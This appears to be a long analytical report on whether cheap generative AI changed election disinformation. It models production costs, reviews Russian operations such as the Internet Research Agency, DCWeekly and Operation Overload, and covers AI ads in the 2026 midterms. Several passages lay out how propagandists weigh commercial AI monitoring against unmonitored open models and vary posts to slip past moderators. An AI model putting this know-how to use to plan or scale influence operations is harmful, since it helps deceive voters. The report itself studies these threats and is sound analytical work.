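The price estimates for the substitutes have a different weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan relied on judgement, without hiring a voice actor, making the substitutes or showing them to voters. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed their analysis in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* (2025), but a reader there objected that "cheap to replicate" isn't the same as "just as easy". The reader worried that if AI makes fakes quicker to produce or more realistic, there will be more of them and people will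 believe more of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan think quality matters little because political falsehoods mostly reach people who already agree with the message, and such people aren't very critical of a clumsy edit. Schneier adds that people often share a meme or an article to show which side they are on, whether or not it is true. Experiments offer some support. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, Hameleers (2024) showed participants political cheap fakes in one experiment and deepfakes in another, and found that disinformation with audiovisual material was no more credible than the same disinformation without it.

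Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the argument about demand applies best to close races in polarised countries where the main parties are equally good at reaching voters, so that people who want false stories already have plenty. It applies less well to a city election that nobody has spread false stories about, or to a false message that the vote has been postponed, which a voter of any party might believe.

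Bangladesh's January 2024 election allows a rough comparison of fakes made with and without AI. In *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, Aman describes two deepfake videos, released before the vote, in which independent candidates appeared to withdraw and ask people to vote for someone else. Their makers had animated still photographs and added computer-generated voices. In other constituencies, people spread the same lie through a fake Facebook account and a forged news graphic, and one candidate reported that a hacker had posted it from his real account. One of the two women in the deepfakes won her seat and the other lost. Aman reports comments from viewers who seemed to believe the videos, but there is no comparable measure for the graphics. The episode therefore shows that people could spread the lie without AI, but not that doing so worked as well.

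### Time, skill and accomplices

A price in dollars leaves out several other costs, and they do not fall equally on everyone.

Lack of editing skill is mainly an obstacle for newcomers. A political party that can't edit video can hire someone who can for a few hundred dollars, a trivial sum for it. An aggrieved resident has to find an editor, ask for a forged statement by the mayor, and hope the editor doesn't refuse or call the police. The money also matters more to the resident. Someone who would never spend $300 on a grudge might well spend $1 and 20 minutes. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate therefore supports the claim that capable actors gained little from cheap generation, but it is much weaker evidence about people who had never hired an editor.

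The risk that an accomplice talks grows with the number of helpers. If each of n helpers has an independent chance p of talking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four helpers (an actor, a camera operator, an editor and a go-between) and a 5% chance for each, the risk is about 19%, compared with 5% for one helper. A party therefore reduces its risk by using fewer helpers. An intelligence service gains less, because its staff work under secrecy rules and p is presumably low already. For the newcomer, the main benefit is not needing anyone's consent. Someone working alone may still leave a trace, since a commercial service may keep records of who paid for a voice and what it was used to say.

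The audit also doesn't measure how quickly somebody can respond to events. An old clip takes minutes to relabel, so AI is no faster for someone who wants to show a riot that never happened. It is faster for someone who wants a particular candidate to comment on that morning's news, because an editor can only rearrange what the candidate has already said, and an impersonator has to be free that day. A large campaign may have an editor on its staff but is unlikely to have an impersonator ready for every opponent. Speed is one of the few advantages that cheap generation gives even to a rich actor, and it matters most in the last days before a vote.

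The best evidence on speed comes from Bangladesh's 2026 election, where campaigning had to stop 48 hours before the polls opened. Fact-checkers documented 95 false claims about the election in those two days, nearly a fifth of the ten-week total. Raso notes that only 11 AI fakes appeared in the same two days, and suggests that people preferred short written claims about cancellations and withdrawals because these were quicker to make and spread.

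Raso's own numbers make the difference look smaller. Over the ten weeks, fact-checkers found 150 political fakes made with AI, or about two a day. Eleven in two days is 5.5 a day, more than two and a half times the average. Political falsehoods of all kinds rose to a little over three times their average. AI fakes therefore rose almost as much, although 11 cases are too few for a firm conclusion. On election day, AI-generated videos showed two more independent candidates appearing to withdraw, while an ordinary post falsely claimed that a third had withdrawn. An unexpected war may give AI a greater advantage. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in 2025, AI-generated content led the false news in Europe for the first time, according to EDMO's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 49 is out*.

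Kapoor and Narayanan priced each fake as a single item, but the saving from AI grows with the number of versions. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told Xinhua (*How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026) that people can get some versions of a post past moderators by changing it slightly each time. Suppose a party wants 50 recordings in which 50 local mayors appear to endorse its candidate. At $300 each, impersonators would cost $15,000, while cloning the voices would take an afternoon and cost very little. A national party could afford the $15,000, but it would have much more trouble finding 50 people who can each imitate a different little-known mayor in the last week of a campaign.

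## How much production cost matters in a whole operation

A national party might save $15,000 by cloning the voices of 50 mayors, but it still has to get the recordings to voters. How much more an actor can do with cheap fakes depends on how much of its budget previously went to making content.

### A fixed budget

Suppose an operation spends a fixed sum every month, and a share s of it goes on making content. The rest, 1 − s, pays for accounts, advertising, influencers, phone calls, managers and rent. If the cost of content then falls by a factor k, each unit of output costs (1 − s) + s/k of what it cost before, because only the content part has shrunk. The same budget therefore buys more output, by a factor of:

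1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Output can't rise by more than a factor of 1/(1 − s), however large k becomes, because the other costs remain. Computer scientists know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a program when only one part of it runs faster. The table shows what happens when content becomes 100 times cheaper.

| Share spent on content (s) | Rise in output, k = 100 | Rise if content were free |
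|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 9.2 times | 10 times |

If content becomes a hundred times cheaper, an operation that spends a tenth of its budget on content can release 11% more, while one that spends nine-tenths can release nine times as much. A second hundredfold fall in cost would add much less. In the middle row, the first fall cuts content from half of the budget to about 1%, so the second would increase output by only another 1%.

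The operator may not want more fakes and could spend the savings on distribution instead. If content takes half its budget and output stays the same, the hundredfold fall in production cost lets it nearly double its spending on distribution. Cheaper content can therefore help even an operation whose main difficulty is reaching an audience, although the gain has the same upper limit.

All of this assumes that the other costs grow in proportion to output, so twice as many videos need twice as much advertising and twice as many accounts. But rent stays the same, and a page that already has followers can carry more posts at no extra cost. If half of the other costs are fixed, output in the middle row rises to 2.94 times its original level instead of 1.98. If all of them are fixed, the operation can make 100 times as many clips, but it won't reach 100 times as many people, because the page's followers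 have limited time to watch.

Other costs can also grow faster than output. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts before the 2016 presidential election, had one such cost. A former employee told the Russian news outlet RBC that whenever Facebook blocked a user, the agency's IT department bought new proxy servers and issued new IP addresses so that work could resume, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory Methods and Figures Revealed*. A bigger operation is easier to notice, so it may lose more accounts for each post it makes. If the other costs grew with the square of output, the middle row would show a rise of only 1.41 times.

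### What two Russian operations spent

Financial records of influence operations are rarely public, but American prosecutors have obtained some. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018) puts the agency's monthly budget at more than $1.25 million by September 2016. By then, more than 80 employees were targeting the United States, but the budget also covered operations in other countries, including Russia.

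An FBI agent described the chief accountant's records in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018). According to these records, the whole project spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. Its proposed budget for the first half of 2018 was over $10 million. Facebook advertisements (about $60,000), Instagram advertisements ($6,000), and bloggers and the development of Twitter accounts ($18,000) together made up less than 1% of that budget.

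The other 99% covered more than content. The accountant also budgeted for rent, rubbish collection, domain names, proxy servers, paid posts and software for managing accounts. The affidavit gives no separate amounts for these items. Staff were probably the largest cost, and many of them did more than write.

RBC's estimates for the American operation alone allow a rough calculation of s. The agency spent $2.3 million on the operation over two years, mostly on Russian staff, and $120,000 of this went to Facebook promotion, according to Nextgov's *Russia's Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017). Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) reports that the agency spent almost $80,000 more on hiring about 100 American activists to stage some 40 rallies. If everything else counts as content, s is about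 0.91.

That is the highest plausible figure, and the true one must be lower because much of the employees' pay, which looks like spending on content, went to distribution. The agency's pages and accounts had up to 6 million subscribers, and in 2016 their posts reportedly reached 30 million people a week, though this doesn't show whether they changed anyone's vote. Advertising can explain only part of that reach. LSU's *Russia and The Mueller Report* counts 3,500 Facebook advertisements, which cost $100,000 in total, or about $30 each. Employees must have built most of the audience themselves by running groups, answering comments and posing as Americans for months. If half of their pay went to distribution, s falls to about 0.46.

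In a second, almost opposite case, prosecutors in September 2024 charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funding and directing a Tennessee video company, which news reports identified as Tenet Media. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024) that the company received about $9.7 million from foreign shell companies between October 2023 and August 2024, and passed about $8.7 million of it to the production companies of three online commentators.

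One of the commentators had more than 2.4 million YouTube subscribers and a contract for $400,000 a month, plus bonuses, to host four weekly videos. Another, with 1.3 million subscribers, received $100,000 per video. Filming a person talking to a camera costs far less than that. The company was paying for their familiar names and existing audiences. One of its founders had warned that advertising would hardly recover the money. Prosecutors say the two commentators didn't know where the money came from, because the founders had told them it came from an invented investor called Eduard Grigoriann.

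The company published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. That works out to about 60 cents per view, not counting views on other platforms. The company had plenty of material, since one of the RT employees supplied roughly 841 clips over about six months, and the staff routinely posted them. The same employee complained to a founder that some of the commentators weren't sharing the company's videos, and asked for at least one share a day from each. The commentators' contracts didn't require them to share the videos.

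If the fees of those three commentators count entirely as distribution, at most $1 million of the $9.7 million was spent on content, and s is about 0.10. The commentators also had production costs, so the next table includes the results if a tenth of their fees was spent on making the videos.

| Operation | What counts as content | s | Rise in output, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, American operation | Everything except advertisements and activists | 0.91 | 10.4 times |
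| Internet Research Agency, American operation | Half of that | 0.46 | 1.8 times |
| Tenet Media | Everything except the three commentators' fees | 0.10 | 1.11 times |
| Tenet Media | The same, plus a tenth of the fees | 0.19 | 1.24 times |

Both operations were run by capable actors, yet the possible gain ranges from 11% to tenfold. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the agency's employees spent their time. The conclusion is firmer for Tenet Media, which spent nine-tenths of its money to reach three commentators' audiences. Even free video would have made little difference to its budget, and a deepfake of a commentator would not have given it access to that commentator's channel.

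### Musser's model of machine-written propaganda

A hundredfold fall in cost is also too optimistic an estimate for many operations, because someone has to check the model's output. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much this checking matters for short social media posts. It uses wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and working speeds of 5 to 25 posts an hour, taken mainly from job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and a similar Russian outfit. A post written by a person cost 44 cents on average, while generating one with a language model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

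Musser assumes that in most campaigns a person would still read each draft and approve it, perhaps after light editing. If a person can check drafts α times as fast as write them, and a share p of the drafts is usable, then:

cost per usable post = (cost of writing a post / α + cost of generating a draft) / p

If checking a draft is six times as fast as writing one, each draft costs about 7 cents to check and 1 cent to generate. If three drafts in four are usable, a usable post costs about 11 cents, a quarter of what a person would charge to write it.

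Nobody knew how fast such checking would be, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of the inputs, with α between 2 and 10. On average, a language model started to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable, though the threshold could be anywhere from 12% to 51%. With 75% usable, it cut the cost of content by about two-thirds. Over a campaign of 10 million tweets, that saved about $3 million (range $430,000 to $9.4 million). Only three states, Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, exceeded 10 million tweets in the data that Twitter released for late 2018 to 2021.

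A saving of two-thirds means that k is 3, not 100. An operation that spends half of its budget on content can then raise output 1.5 times, and one that spends 90% can raise it 2.5 times instead of 9.2. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but even if every draft were usable, the post in the example would cost 8 cents and k would be about 5, because a person would still be reading each one. To raise k much further, an operator has to stop checking drafts or check only a few. Musser thinks this could work for campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

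Musser's cost model also covers companies that monitor how customers use a language model and ban those who misuse it. Musser assumes that a banned propagandist can open a new account with between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, which costs about $7 at Russian wages. If the company catches fewer than one draft in 1,000, the bans barely affect the budget. If the propagandist's only alternative is to pay writers, the company would need to catch about 4% of drafts to make the language model not worth using.

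But the propagandist can usually switch to an open model, which nobody can monitor once it has been downloaded. If the best open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, even perfectly tuned monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-tweet campaign, because the propagandist would switch rather than pay more.

Size matters because switching has a cost of its own. In one of Musser's scenarios, adapting an open model costs $600 and makes it as good as the monitored service, which catches one draft in 1,000. Switching then pays for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. For a state that plans 10 million posts, $600 is nothing. For a resident who wants 50 posts about the mayor, it comes to $12 a post, so the resident stays with the commercial service and its rules. Access controls therefore bind newcomers more than capable actors, who have the least need of the service.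 (The gap has probably narrowed since 2023, because open models have improved and need less adapting.)

By the same arithmetic, states have little reason to build their own language models. Musser put the cost of training one at $4.6 million and found that doing so would be cheaper overall than adapting an open model only above roughly 410 million posts. If that holds for video too, it weakens Hwang's forecast that the greatest threat would come from sophisticated actors with custom-built tools.

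Propagandists may not behave as the model assumes. Musser notes that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations long after they became possible, and that AI images spread only once easy tools appeared. In 2023 some Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusals, apparently because nobody had read them first. Propagandists this careless may put up with a monitored service even when a free alternative would be cheaper. A government department whose status depends on its headcount might not want to save labour.

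### From text to video

Musser wrote about text but thought the model could extend to images and video if some of its quantities were redefined. For example, checking a picture might include having a designer touch it up. Three differences between text and these media seem important.

The first is that the human alternative costs far more per item. Take a clip that an editor would make for $300. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI attempt costs $5 to generate and $2 to check, and that one in five is good enough. A usable clip then costs $35, so k is between 8 and 9. AI would still be cheaper than the editor if only one attempt in 40 worked, whereas for tweets about one in four must work.

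There are also far fewer items. The saving on ten such clips would be $2,650, a large sum for a resident but about what Tenet Media received every two hours. A campaign that needs one good video gains little from economies of scale.

Finally, a monitoring system has few chances to detect someone who makes only a few attempts. If it catches 1% of drafts, someone who makes five attempts at one clip has a 95% chance of escaping detection. At the same rate, a tweet campaign with 13 million drafts would lead to about 130,000 bans. To stop a single clip, a service has to refuse to make it, because banning the user afterwards is too late.

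### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Tenet Media's finances fit an argument that sceptics have made since well before 2024, and that Kapoor and Narayanan have made prominently. They argue that attention has always been harder to get than false content. An operation has to buy attention or build an audience, and platforms keep removing fake accounts. If these costs limit an operation, making its content cheaper changes little, which corresponds to a low s in the formula.

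The argument is strong for anyone trying to reach a whole country. The AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterms, which cost over $600,000 each on average, are another example. If filming such an advertisement would have cost $60,000 and AI eliminated that cost, the campaign could run about a tenth more of them on the same budget.

The argument is weaker for small electorates. A resident who posts a fake recording of the mayor in a town's Facebook group pays nothing for distribution, because the group already exists and its members pass the recording on. For that person s is close to 1, and the cost of making the recording may have been the only obstacle. The argument also doesn't cover a clip so striking that strangers or journalists spread it for free, but few clips spread that way and nobody can rely on it.

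### What people in Taiwan and India said

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Generative Propaganda*, based on interviews with 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The 35 in Taiwan were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The 37 in India also included "creators", such as influencers, political consultants and advertisers. Defenders in both places had expected hostile deepfakes but saw few. Daepp and colleagues reject cost, quality and distribution as the explanation. They found that legal risk, reputation and social context mattered more.

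Several Indian creators were afraid of the law. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded a synthetic media company, stopped making deepfakes for a while after a fake video of a film actress caused a national outcry, and later signed an ethical pledge with other developers and put a visible watermark on the company's work. Others were protecting their careers. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, said people in a small industry would find out about anything shady and stop offering work. Many creators therefore made AI content that was obviously artificial or flattered its subject. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav made a candidate's picture "more cartoony" on purpose, and thought the result persuaded people just as well.

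Social context limits what a fake can achieve. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised a fake video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party without using any software. Chiu reasoned that newspapers around the world would have reported the endorsement if it were real.

Legal and reputational risks don't appear in any budget, but the formula can include them as another cost that AI doesn't reduce. Suppose a consultant can get a fake made for $300 and sees a 1% chance that it will lead to $50,000 in fines and lost business. The expected loss is $500, so each fake costs $800 in total. If AI cuts the $300 to $3, the total falls to $503, and the consultant can make about 1.6 times as many fakes for the same combined cost, not 100 times as many. A consultant who finds a 1% chance of ruin unacceptable won't make any fakes, even at the lower price.

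The price itself can matter very little. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that fewer people used ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, for fakes after it introduced a fee of $1 a month. Hardly anyone could have found a dollar too expensive, but the fee required a payment account with a name on it.

These limits mostly affect people whom the police or customers can find. They do little to stop a foreign state, or an anonymous group that can abandon its accounts and open new ones. Distribution costs should matter more to such actors, but Daepp and colleagues found that money could often buy distribution too. Political campaigns in India hired influencers, paid "content farms" that had built up audiences for sale, and sent messages directly through encrypted apps. Daepp and colleagues present this grey market as evidence against the distribution argument. It does show that platforms'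 limits can't stop a rich campaign, but the campaign still has to pay for reach, and the more it pays, the lower s becomes. In that respect the grey market supports the argument about budgets, as Tenet Media does.

The more serious challenge is that AI may also lower the other costs, for example by helping accounts survive longer so that they need replacing less often. Political operators used to paste the same message into many accounts, which made the accounts easy to spot. One Indian influencer explained that posts written with ChatGPT vary enough to stop fact-checkers from recognising a paid campaign. People still did the posting, because their labour was cheap. In Taiwan, phrases from mainland China and mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones used to give foreign accounts away. AI now imitates Taiwanese usage, according to Wang in *Generative Propaganda Explained*,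 a summary by one of the paper's co-authors.

Daepp and colleagues describe similar gains across languages and formats. Shrivastav, who is from North India, could work anywhere in the country because local staff used ChatGPT to translate the local language into English and sent over the translations. Content farms that used to publish text moved into video, which fact-checkers find harder to trace because most video platforms have no reverse search.

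If AI also divides the other costs by a factor m, output rises by:

1 / ((1 − s)/m + s/k)

If production takes half the budget (s = 0.5) and becomes 100 times cheaper (k = 100), and everything else becomes half as expensive (m = 2), output rises to 3.9 times its original level. It would rise to 1.98 times if only production became cheaper. The ceiling of 1/(1 − s) no longer applies when other costs fall too, so an operation that spends little on content may gain a lot. Tenet Media's output could have nearly doubled if AI had halved the price of an audience, but there is no sign that AI makes popular commentators cheaper.

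We can't estimate m from the interviews, because nobody measured how long accounts lasted before and after AI, or what it cost to run them. The researchers spoke to no creators in Taiwan, so claims about the operators' methods there come from the people trying to catch them. The Indian evidence on legal risk has a different weakness, because anyone who had made a damaging deepfake and got away with it had good reason to avoid an interview with Microsoft researchers.

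## What states and funded campaigns did once generation was cheap

People who run hostile operations for a state rarely give interviews, so the best evidence about them is the material they published. If capable actors gain little from cheap generation, those who adopted AI should have kept releasing about as many fakes as before, with about the same effect. In the earlier formula for added harm, N₁ would stay close to N₀ and h₁ close to h₀.

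### A fake newspaper before and after AI

The clearest record comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina, exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Its operators had used an off-the-shelf publishing template and invented the journalists. Before the exposure, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything on the site. Their paper, *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. (The study of Taiwan and India by Daepp and colleagues has the same main title.)

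Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word from a few outlets, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and sometimes replaced the name of the source with their own. From that day on, they used a language model to rewrite the articles. The switch is easy to date because the operators published some of the model's notes by mistake. One article from the first day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Notes in other articles showed that the operators had told the model to be cynical about the American government or to favour Trump over Biden. Some notes scored the original story for importance, so AI probably helped to choose the articles as well.

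After its operators adopted AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The operators had cut back sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues cautiously used the busier period before that as the baseline.

The range of subjects grew too. Wack and colleagues used software to sort the text into 28 topics, then measured each article's spread across them as entropy, which is zero for a single topic and rises as the mix gets broader. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. In a separate test, another model scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The war that began in Israel and Gaza that October explains only part of this, because sizeable increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

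These changes suggest that AI helped the operators mainly by altering and translating articles. Copying an article takes almost no work, so a language model can't have saved them much writing. But before AI, they could copy only articles that already had the slant they wanted. With it, they could make a Fox News report more hostile to the government or translate a story from Russian state media, which would otherwise have required an editor or a translator.

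To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers surveyed 880 American adults. They showed one group ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch, and another group ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the website about equally credible in both cases, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

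That is a fairly good result for GPT-3, since people had written the older articles for other outlets. However, a survey with ten articles on each side could easily miss a small loss of persuasiveness. The participants had also agreed to read what they were given, whereas a real website has to attract readers. If the audience stayed the same size while the number of articles more than doubled, the average article had less than half as many readers as before.

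Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out another change inside the operation at the same time. They also say they don't know what the articles cost or exactly what the operators wanted, and that the change of topics may have been an accident. The study covers only text, where copying was already an easy substitute for generation, and that substitute isn't available for a recording of a candidate saying something they never said.

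### What the rise in output implies about costs

If DCWeekly's budget stayed the same and all its other costs grew in line with output, the budget-share formula implies that production took at least 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of the budget before the switch to AI. If the share had been smaller, even free production would not have left enough money for 2.4 times the output.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

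| Assumption | Smallest possible share spent on production |
|---|---|
| Constant budget, other costs grow with output | 58% |
| The same, but half of the other costs are fixed | 41% |
| As in the first row, but the budget grew by half | 38% |
| As in the first row, but production became only three times cheaper | 88% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because a website's template and domain name cost about the same however many articles it carries. If all the other costs were fixed, we could infer nothing about the share from the rise in output. The last row uses the threefold saving from Musser's model for social media posts checked by a person. Since the operators published the language model's notes to itself, they can't have been checking very carefully, so their saving may have been larger.

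Even 58% would apply only to the website, not the whole operation. Most of the site's articles served to make it look genuine. The important ones were just over a dozen completely fabricated stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One falsely claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues did not test whether AI increased the number of such stories. The 2.4-fold rise was therefore mostly in filler, and the harm from the operation may have grown much less.

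But the filler also made the outlet easy to replace, since a few people could fill a new site with thousands of plausible articles. After the exposure, the operators quickly set up several similar websites that posed as the newspapers of other American cities. The factor m in the wider version of the formula stood for this kind of saving on costs other than production, and the saving may have been worth more to the operators than the extra articles.

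### Operation Overload: more fakes, uncertain reach

A second Russian-linked operation uses pictures, audio and video as well as text. It sends fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers, apparently to waste their time, and also posts them online. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* introduces the third report on the operation by CheckFirst and Reset Tech, which investigated it together. The fakes impersonated more than 180 people and institutions, often using a news organisation's logo or a journalist's cloned voice. They were about politics in Ukraine, France and Germany, and more recently Poland and Moldova.

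The investigators found 230 separate items from July 2023 to June 2024 and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025, a rise from about 19 a month to about 65, or 3.4 times. The operators used more AI in the second period, but other changes could explain part of the increase. The later items include deceptively edited material as well as synthetic media, the operation had spread to more platforms, and after two earlier reports the investigators presumably knew better where to look. Nothing suggests that the budget stayed constant, and the operators were paying networks of accounts on X to spread their posts, so the formula can't give a useful estimate here.

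According to WIRED's account of the report, the operators took a real video of a French academic and added a cloned voice that made the academic appear to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right AfD. Editing the original could not have produced those words. Without voice cloning, an operation that produces 65 items a month with dozens of different faces would need a great many impersonators.

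None of these counts measures how many real people saw the fakes. When hired accounts share a post, its views and reposts go up even if no voter reads it. Suppose each fake reached 5,000 real people in the first period and 1,500 in the second. Total reach would have barely risen, from about 95,000 people a month to 97,500, although the number of fakes more than tripled. Graphika's review of AI-assisted operations, described earlier, found that few real users engaged with them, so such a fall in reach per fake is plausible.

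However, this operation's volume can do harm even when its fakes have no audience. If a fact-checker needs three hours per item, 19 items a month take 57 hours and 65 take 195, which is more than one person's full-time work. CheckFirst counted over 700 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers since September 2024. It also warns journalists that reporting on a single fake can spread it further. A newsroom that debunks a fake nobody had seen gives it an audience its makers could not reach themselves. CheckFirst advises journalists to describe the wider campaign whenever they mention a fake.

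In this case, cheap generation mainly helps a capable actor produce more. Russia could certainly have paid for any one of the 587 items before AI, but it would have been much harder to pay for all of them, at a steady rate and in several languages, when most would reach almost nobody.

### Hired actors when AI was available

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian group that researchers have also linked to DCWeekly. Its best-known videos from the 2024 American election were staged with actors. In September 2024 Microsoft reported on one in which an actor falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring someone in a hit-and-run in 2011. The story appeared on the website of a fictitious San Francisco television station, and the video got millions of views. The next month another video seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal votes for Trump. The FBI and two other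 federal agencies attributed it to Russians the day after it appeared, and county officials said the ballots and envelopes were not genuine.

Both videos fit the argument that capable actors gain little from cheaper deepfakes. The group had money, and people linked to it had been using a language model for a year, but it still chose to film a performer for its most important fakes. Microsoft had reported in August 2024 that many state-linked operations had also tried generative AI and then gone back to simple edits, false captions and stolen logos.

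Using real footage made sense because AI is most useful for showing a particular real person, and neither video did that. The accuser in the Harris video was invented, so any unfamiliar face would do, and the Bucks County video needed only a pair of hands and some printed paper. Real footage also contains no traces of a generator for a detector to find.

The choice may be weaker evidence about later years, because video generators in 2024 were still poor at showing people speaking for a minute or more. By 2025, the generator behind the fake street interviews in Bangladesh could have produced the video of Harris's accuser. Storm-1516's methods did become more mixed. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, counted 77 of the group's operations from August 2023 to early March 2025 and described both staged scenes and deepfakes. In December 2025 the German foreign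 ministry said the group's methods against that year's federal election included deepfakes, fake news websites and invented witnesses.

But the older methods continued. Shortly before the German vote, videos seemed to show ballot papers in Leipzig without the AfD. German authorities attributed them to the same group. As in Bucks County, a printer was enough to fabricate evidence of a rigged count. The 77 operations amount to about four a month, compared with Operation Overload's 65 items. The two counts use different units, but they suggest different strategies. Storm-1516 puts more effort into each story and its route to an audience, so a cheaper clip makes little difference to it.

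### What Microsoft and OpenAI have counted

Technology companies can see a wider range of operations than academics can. Microsoft found more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, over twice as many as in July 2024 and more than ten times as many as in 2023. The increase is clear, but the counts include material unrelated to elections and cover only one month of each year.

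It also measures the use of AI, not the total number of fakes. Suppose a state released 300 fakes in each of those months and used AI to make 20 of them in the first year, 90 in the second and 210 in the third. The count of AI fakes would rise more than tenfold even though the total stayed the same. To tell whether output had grown, an analyst would also need the number of fakes made without AI, which the counts for Operation Overload include.

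OpenAI has given more detail about particular operations. In August 2024 it banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and comments about the American presidential election. Most of the social media posts it identified got few or no likes, shares or comments. In October 2026 it disclosed another Iranian operation, which used fake reporters. Inventing reporters doesn't require AI, and DCWeekly had a whole staff of them. A language model mainly makes it easier to produce a lot of fluent English for them to publish.

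Iran's use of ChatGPT is a little surprising, because Musser's model implies that a state with a large campaign should prefer an open model that nobody can monitor. Perhaps the operators found the commercial service better or more convenient, and thought a ban would do them little harm. We can't tell from the disclosures how common this choice is, because an AI company sees only the people who use its own products. An operation that runs an open model on its own computers won't appear in OpenAI's reports.

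### AI advertisements in the American midterms

Parties and campaigns are also capable actors, and most act openly and legally. Their use of AI grew far more suddenly than states' use did. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project identified more than $137 million of spending on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns.

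The Wesleyan Media Project published two earlier counts in 2026, one in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May) and the other in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (September).

| Date of count | AI ads | Spending | Average per ad | Republican share of ads | Ads that disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | about $488,000 | 80% | 31% |
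| 11 October | 220 | just over $137 million | about $623,000 | 81% | 27% |

All three counts are too low. The researchers looked for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports and had their own staff flag suspicious images. They could catch an obvious deepfake, such as one from the race for governor of Maine in which Barack Obama pats the back of a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash, but would usually miss an AI-generated handshake used in place of stock footage.

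The average of about $623,000 is nearly all airtime, since AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, estimated what each advertiser spent on television and online. If each of the 220 ads had cost $20,000 to produce, production would come to $4.4 million, or about 3% of the total.

The growth between the last two counts is further evidence of this. In about five weeks the list gained 56 ads and $57 million, or roughly $1 million for each new ad. Advertisers buy more airtime as an election approaches, and some of the new money must have gone on showing ads already on the list, because the cost of producing an ad is very unlikely to have suddenly doubled.

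The rise from $50,000 to $137 million, a factor of about 2,700, shows that campaigns became willing to put AI material on television. It doesn't show how much they saved or how many more ads they made. The total counts spending on airtime, so a campaign that generates one clip for $100 and buys $1 million of airtime adds $1 million, while a supporter who generates 50 clips and posts them for free adds nothing.

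Spending is also an imperfect measure of reach. In the two weeks up to 11 October, pro-Republican advertisers spent 36% more on Senate ads than pro-Democratic advertisers but aired only 20% more broadcast spots, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more for each ad. Republican advertisers accounted for 88% of the spending on AI ads, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). That money might have reached more viewers if the candidates had spent it themselves.

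AI ads were still a small share of campaign ad spending. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races in those two weeks alone, more than three times the cost of all known AI ads since the cycle began. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by the end of October. Known AI ads made up roughly 2% of that.

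### Why campaigns waited until 2026

Price was probably not the main reason campaigns didn't start earlier. A voice clone already cost $1 in January 2024, and a presidential campaign could have paid for a good deepfake well before that. Quality may be one reason for the delay. Greenwood notes that the tools have since become more precise and easier to use, and this matters more for a television commercial than for a crackly phone call.

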